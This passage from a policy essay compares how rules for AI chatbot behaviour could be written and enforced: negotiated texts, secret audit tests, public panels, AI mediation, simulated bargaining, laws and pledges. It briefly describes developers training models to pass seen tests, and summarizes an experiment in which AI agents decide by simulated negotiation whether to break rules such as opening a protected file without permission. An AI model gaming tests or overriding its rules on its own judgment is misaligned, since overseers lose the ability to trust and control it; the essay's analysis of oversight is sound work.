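The parties would first need to publish tests for each clause. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan recommends that developers report test results for every behavior in their specifications, publish results from real use after release, and describe serious violations. Chan warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to make their rules vaguer or leave out the difficult ones. A negotiated text offers some protection against this if the developer can't change it without the other parties' consent.

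Some tests should stay secret, because a developer can train a model to pass any test conversation it has seen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the well-known result that teachers paid for test scores may spend less time on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. A developer penalized for the word "friend" might likewise remove the word and focus less on whether the 15-year-old girl had stopped seeing her friends.

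An outside auditor could hold the secret tests, and would need a lot of them. Suppose a chatbot breaks the clause in one of every 1,000 conversations with teenagers. A test of 1,000 conversations would find no violations about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), while a test of 3,000 would find none about 5% of the time. The auditor would also need samples of real conversations, with identifying details removed. *SpecEval* proposes that, at a minimum, a model should satisfy its developer's specification when judged by the developer's own models. That would catch clear failures, but a parent has good reason to want a second judge that the developer didn't train.

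Chan notes that the EU's code for general-purpose AI already requires companies to submit their specifications to the AI Office. But their duty to document compliance probably covers only behavior connected to systemic risks, which could exclude much of an agreement on dependency.

An agreed text needs a way to settle disputes over its meaning. A small panel, with members chosen by each side and a neutral chair, could review the conversations on which judges disagree and publish its decisions as new examples. OpenAI compares its own process to a constitution that relies on later rulings for cases nobody foresaw, but OpenAI makes those rulings itself. An independent panel would have to decide cases within days or weeks to keep up with new models. It would also need the same access to conversations as the auditor, or its authority would be only formal.

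Finally, the developer has to face a penalty for breaking the agreement. The contract could set a maximum failure rate on the secret tests, since no current model is perfect and penalizing every bad reply would be unreasonable. It could also name the judge in advance and give the developer a short time to fix serious problems. A developer that missed the deadline would have to switch off the feature for minors until the model passed. This would probably worry a developer more than a modest fine, and it would stop the harm. But it would also take the chatbot away from the boy who can't sleep, so the parties should decide beforehand what he gets instead.

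## How does negotiation compare with other ways of writing the rules?

The parties negotiating a rule on emotional dependency would have to agree on sample conversations, secret tests, and a panel to interpret the rule. It would be much easier for a company to survey the public, for a legislature to decide, or for a language model to estimate what everyone would accept. We can judge these methods by the same criteria as negotiation: representativeness, capture, time and money, durability, and later conflict.

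### Companies that ask for outside input

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English. Each person saw five to 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, which the participants had not read.

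People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing would have scored 50% if OpenAI compared the answers two at a time. The model had also learned from human preference data, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec.

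OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, with some help from AI, and internal reviewers decided which to adopt. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, gives one example. The Model Spec now makes clear that ChatGPT may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience, as long as the content doesn't manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. This change clarified an existing rule.

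The reviewers turned down two popular requests. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to tailor political content more closely to its audience, but OpenAI thought this risked individualized political targeting on a large scale. Many also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said needed more research and safeguards. Seven weeks later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that OpenAI had decided to allow erotica for adults and was being criticized for it.

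OpenAI was probably right about political targeting. Participants judged each answer separately, so nobody asked them to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of ten million voters. But only OpenAI could decide whether a popular request was dangerous or merely premature. We can't tell from the survey whether it influenced the decision on erotica, because OpenAI was already inclined to allow it.

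In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), the same participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. On average, participants wanted the answer to include relevant Islamic context but to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The researchers then made a short list for each prompt of up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict, and the list for this prompt included neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. Participants never saw the criteria that others had added, so they couldn't answer an objection or suggest a compromise.

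In a follow-up study with 982 people, scores based on these criteria summarized the crowd fairly well, matching its combined ranking about 75% of the time. But they predicted which of two answers a particular person would prefer just over 60% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing.

Anthropic relied more on individual reviewers for the constitution it published in January 2026. Anthropic lists five of its own people and "several Claude models" as authors, along with many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that two of the fifteen external reviewers were Catholic clergy. One was a California pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and the other an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology.

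A reviewer who reads the whole document can notice conflicts between its parts, unlike someone who ranks answers to a dozen prompts. But the bishop had no mandate to accept the text on behalf of Catholics or anyone else. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suggested that the constitution's significance would depend partly on which outsiders help shape it.

Both methods cost far less than negotiation, and OpenAI's survey covered more countries than any of the negotiating committees discussed so far. Neither method limits the company's influence much, because participants and reviewers can't withhold anything the company needs. The company can also change the rules whenever it likes. There is no good evidence on whether asking for input reduces later conflict.

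### Asking a sample of the public

In 2023 researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project went further and trained a model on principles that the public had chosen (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 US adults who were representative in age, gender, income and region, though all of them had to have some familiarity with generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The researchers cut the proposals to 275 by removing duplicates and anything irrelevant, offensive or unclear.

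The researchers didn't simply pick the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, and the researchers scored each statement *s* by multiplying its support in the two groups:

score(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cutoff was about 0.72. Suppose 95% of group A and 50% of group B agreed with a statement. Group A had about 65% of the participants, so 79% of the whole sample would agree, but the statement would score only 0.475 (0.95 × 0.50) and fail. A statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

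*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that this process still involves a kind of majority rule, which is true for minorities too small to form their own group. OpenAI described this problem occurring in public dialogues it had funded earlier. Every session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and the majority outvoted them. On a negotiating committee, their representative could have blocked consensus or agreed in exchange for something else.

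Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written from the public's principles and the other by Anthropic. The two texts shared about half their ideas. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions the researchers tested, including disability. It answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 72.4% for the other model, and did equally well at math. People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful and harmless.

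This is good evidence that a developer can train a model on public input without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, since the researchers had no direct way to measure whether it followed its principles. They also left the model to resolve any conflicts between principles. One of the public's principles, "Choose the response that is most friendly", seems sensible for a model that answers cooking questions, but a companion chatbot that followed it with a lonely fourteen-year-old might well encourage emotional dependency.

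A deliberative forum gives participants more time to think about such conflicts. In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on AI agents, which can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the companies involved. The forum had a representative sample of 503 people from India and the United States, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

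The two guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them. Answers to the second could help a company design a product, but they wouldn't settle what an agent should refuse to do. A representative sample makes it hard to fill the panel with one side's supporters, but whoever chooses the questions still has a lot of influence over what the public appears to want.

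California's government has also asked the public about AI, through an online program called Engaged California that it opened to every resident in May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes that received the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Parents and tech workers with strong opinions were presumably more likely to take part than people who rarely think about AI, so the participants may not be typical Californians. The themes are also too broad to help a developer decide how a chatbot should reply to a particular message. But legislators could use them to choose which problems to work on, and the governor's office said the recommendations would help guide policy.

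In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and answers to neither AI companies nor national governments. Such an assembly would be much harder for a company to control. It would still need someone to carry out its decisions, and the institutions with the power to do that are mostly governments and the companies themselves.

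Public panels therefore do well on coverage and resist capture fairly well. They are much less of a burden on participants than a seat on a negotiating committee, but their members can't bind anyone, and nobody can vote them out. A panel's recommendation lasts only if an institution adopts it. Panels can also easily miss children. The people sampled for the public constitution were all adults, so they included nobody whom New York's chatbot law is meant to protect.

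### Letting an AI look for agreement

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a system that Google DeepMind researchers built to help groups agree on a statement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) reports tests of it with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of about five. Each member privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which drafts to show the group. The members ranked those drafts and criticized the winner, and the system wrote new versions.

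In 75 groups, the researchers compared the system's statements with ones written by a group member acting as mediator. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had training and a financial incentive but weren't professionals, so we don't know how the system would compare with an experienced facilitator.

The groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members on the two sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group split three to two, one person switching to the larger side raises the gap by 40 points, so the average change was equivalent to about one such switch in every five groups. People who only read one another's opinions, without a mediator, did not move closer together.

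The system didn't just repeat the majority's view. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements. The weight rose to 36% after members criticized the statements. The results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the UK population. Members moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit didn't change.

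This is a promising way to draft text, but participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas a developer that signed a rule limiting memory might lose money for years. Aiming for the highest approval can also lead the system to write vague sentences, as negotiators do. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later essay about the system, acknowledges that seeking agreement across a very large group might produce short, bland statements. The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding agreement at each table, and then combining the results in stages that participants can inspect.

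The essay also cautions that the model that predicts people's rankings may misread those who write in nonstandard English, and suggests letting participants see and correct its predictions. It adds that people who never meet have less chance to build trust, which they may need to carry out an agreement later. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should complement the human and relational parts of deliberation.

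### Letting an AI predict the agreement

A more radical idea is to leave people out of most of the bargaining. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from the view that an AI should do what the affected parties would agree to under good conditions. The AI can't assemble those parties for every decision, so they propose using the least resource-intensive method that is accurate enough for the situation. The AI can follow a rule in ordinary cases, but it should simulate a negotiation in unusual cases with high stakes and ask people to hold a real one for some new problems.

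One way to define the ideal agreement comes from the mathematician John Nash. For every possible rule *x*, the model works out how much better off each party would be than without an agreement and multiplies these gains together:

(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ)

Here *u*ᵢ(*x*) is how much party *i* values rule *x*, and *d*ᵢ is what that party gets if the talks fail. The model selects the rule with the highest product among those that leave no party worse off than if the talks failed.

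In the earlier example of a developer and a child-safety group, if failed talks would leave each side with 4 points, only the middle rule benefits both, and its product is (5 − 4) × (6 − 4) = 2. If failure would give the developer 7 and the group 1, only the weak rule benefits both, with a product of (8 − 7) × (3 − 1) = 2. An accurate simulation would therefore choose the weak rule, as the real negotiators would. Levine and colleagues rule out agreements that depend on deception, manipulation or coercion, but a developer that can carry on as before doesn't need any of these. Whoever designs the simulation has to decide whether its starting point should be fairer than the real one.

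The paper also includes a small experiment, for which the researchers wrote 240 cases where an AI agent had to decide whether to break a common rule, such as not opening someone's protected file without permission. In the easy cases, breaking the rule mainly helped whoever broke it. In the hard ones, it helped everyone, including the person the rule protected. Models told to follow rules did very well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose between the two methods came out in between.

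The researchers decided which answers were correct, so the experiment shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning but doesn't show that they can predict what people would accept. A better test would be to give the same cases to real parents, teenagers and developers, let them negotiate, and measure how often the model predicted the result.

Even a model that predicted every result correctly would face the main objection to hypothetical agreements, that nobody has actually consented.

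Levine and colleagues still see a role for actual bargaining, which they say is especially important in new situations where many parties need a definite settlement. They also suggest that AI systems could argue on behalf of different stakeholders and that a committee of people could accept or reject the resulting bargains. Defenders can add that we rely on presumed consent all the time. If a pipe bursts while a neighbor is away, most people would break a window to turn off the water, and most neighbors would be grateful.

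The reply works well for cases like the burst pipe, where the person whose consent we presume benefits and can complain afterwards. It works less well for the 17-year-old who is afraid of her father and asks a chatbot to stop referring her to her parents. She and her father want opposite things, so the model has to weigh their claims, and neither may find out how it did. A committee could approve the general approach, but that would be the committee's consent, and the girl and her father might have no more connection to the committee than to OpenAI.

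Simulation has one advantage in representativeness, which is that adding another party takes almost no effort. A model could consider the interests of a former wife whose address a user wants to find, even though no convener has ever heard of her. But how well she is represented depends entirely on how well the model imagines her, and the company that trains the model could, deliberately or not, make the simulated parties more agreeable than the real ones.

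### Laws, agency rules and pledges

Legislatures and agencies can make a rule binding on companies that dislike it, which none of these methods can do alone. Voters can also remove the legislators responsible. New York didn't need any chatbot developer's consent to restrict how companion chatbots talk to minors, and its rule applies to small developers that no convener would have invited.

However, legislation shares some of the problems that critics see in negotiation. Companies help draft some bills, and business comments appear to have the most effect on agency rules. Teenagers can't vote, and a chatbot user in Kenya has no representative in New York's legislature. Laws last until a new majority changes them, which can take a long time, but Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. People also sue over ordinary agency rules, though apparently no more often than over negotiated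 ones.

Governments and companies can also make agreements with each other. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord is a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

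The companies and the White House agreed on these commitments much faster than parties agree on a federal negotiated rule, partly because so few parties had to agree. Parents, workers and users had no vote. The companies could refuse any commitment they disliked, and a company that already had a safety team gave up little by promising to form one. The commitments will probably last as long as both the companies and the White House find them useful. They also concern how companies organize themselves, so they don't cover what a chatbot should say to a child.

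### The methods compared

| Method | Representativeness | Capture | Time and money | Durability | Later conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Organized groups, some of which answer to members | Vetoes limit it, but parties that can walk away do best | High | Good if every party would lose by reopening the deal | Lawsuits about as common as for ordinary rules |
| Company drafting with outside input | Can cover many countries, but participants have no constituents | The company keeps control | Low | The company can change the rules at any time | Little evidence |
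| Public samples and panels | Broad, but children and small minorities are easy to miss | Hard to pack, but organizers choose the questions | Low to moderate | Depends on who adopts the result | Little evidence |
| Agreement found by AI | Can include many people | Depends on who builds the system | Low | Depends on who adopts the result | Less division in experiments, no evidence on real rules |
| Agreement predicted by AI | Can include absent people, who can't correct it | Depends on who builds the model | Very low for each case | Can change with every new model | No evidence |
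| Laws and agency rules | Voters, but not children or foreign users | Business is often influential | Moderate to high | Good until the majority changes | Lawsuits are common, but courts can settle them |
| Pledges between governments and companies | Only the signers have a vote | High risk | Low | Lasts while it suits the signers | Too early to say |

### Which methods work together?

A negotiating committee can get a developer's agreement but may overlook people who don't belong to an organization. A public panel can say what people want, though it can't make a developer do it. It would make sense for a panel to set the aims and for negotiators to work out the details.

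For example, a panel of parents, teenagers and other members of the public might decide that a chatbot should keep a teenager's secrets unless the teenager is in danger. The negotiators would then have to agree on what counts as danger, whom the chatbot should tell the teenager to contact, and whether the company should ever alert someone itself. Settling these questions would take people who know how chatbots, crisis lines and child-protection laws work. The panel could then meet again to check whether the details matched its aim. This would make it harder for the negotiators to define danger so narrowly or broadly that the panel's decision no longer mattered.

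The panel would add little to the total time. The 200 people in the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly spent three hours each, or 600 hours together, which is about 1% of the 55,600 hours that a negotiating committee of 25 might need. A proper panel would take longer, since the virtual assembly heard no experts, but even ten times as long would be only 6,000 hours.

A survey could help the negotiators choose what to discuss. OpenAI's researchers dropped conflicting criteria because they wanted a short, consistent list, but a committee should focus on those conflicts. If nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot should admit uncertainty, the committee can accept that rule quickly and leave more time for a disputed subject such as secrecy.

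The facilitator could also use an AI mediator to ask each negotiator privately what they could accept and to draft text that might satisfy everyone. The mediator would then have each side's minimum terms, so a parents' group negotiating with OpenAI would have good reason to refuse to use OpenAI's own model. The parties could instead use a model that none of them had built and run it on a computer the facilitator controlled. They would still need to test the draft on particular conversations.

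Predicted agreements could be useful between meetings. Suppose the committee settles 100 sample conversations, and a model uses them to decide thousands of similar ones. Every month the committee could review 50 random decisions, along with any that users had complained about. It could let the model continue if it rejected only one or two, but if it rejected 15, it could suspend the model's authority over that kind of case and negotiate the question itself. Teenagers still wouldn't have consented to each decision, but people who had negotiated on their behalf would regularly check the predictions.

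None of this gives a developer much reason to accept a rule it dislikes. A legislature could give it a reason by setting a strict rule that applies unless the parties agree on something better by a deadline. The legislature should define "better", perhaps by requiring an agency to confirm that the agreed rule protects children at least as well. Otherwise a developer could escape the strict rule by persuading one friendly charity to sign a weak one.

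Even the White House accord could support a negotiated rule. An outside auditor at OpenAI needs a standard to check against, and if the company writes the only one, the auditor can mostly just confirm that OpenAI does what it says. A specification that parents and teenagers had helped negotiate would be a more useful standard.
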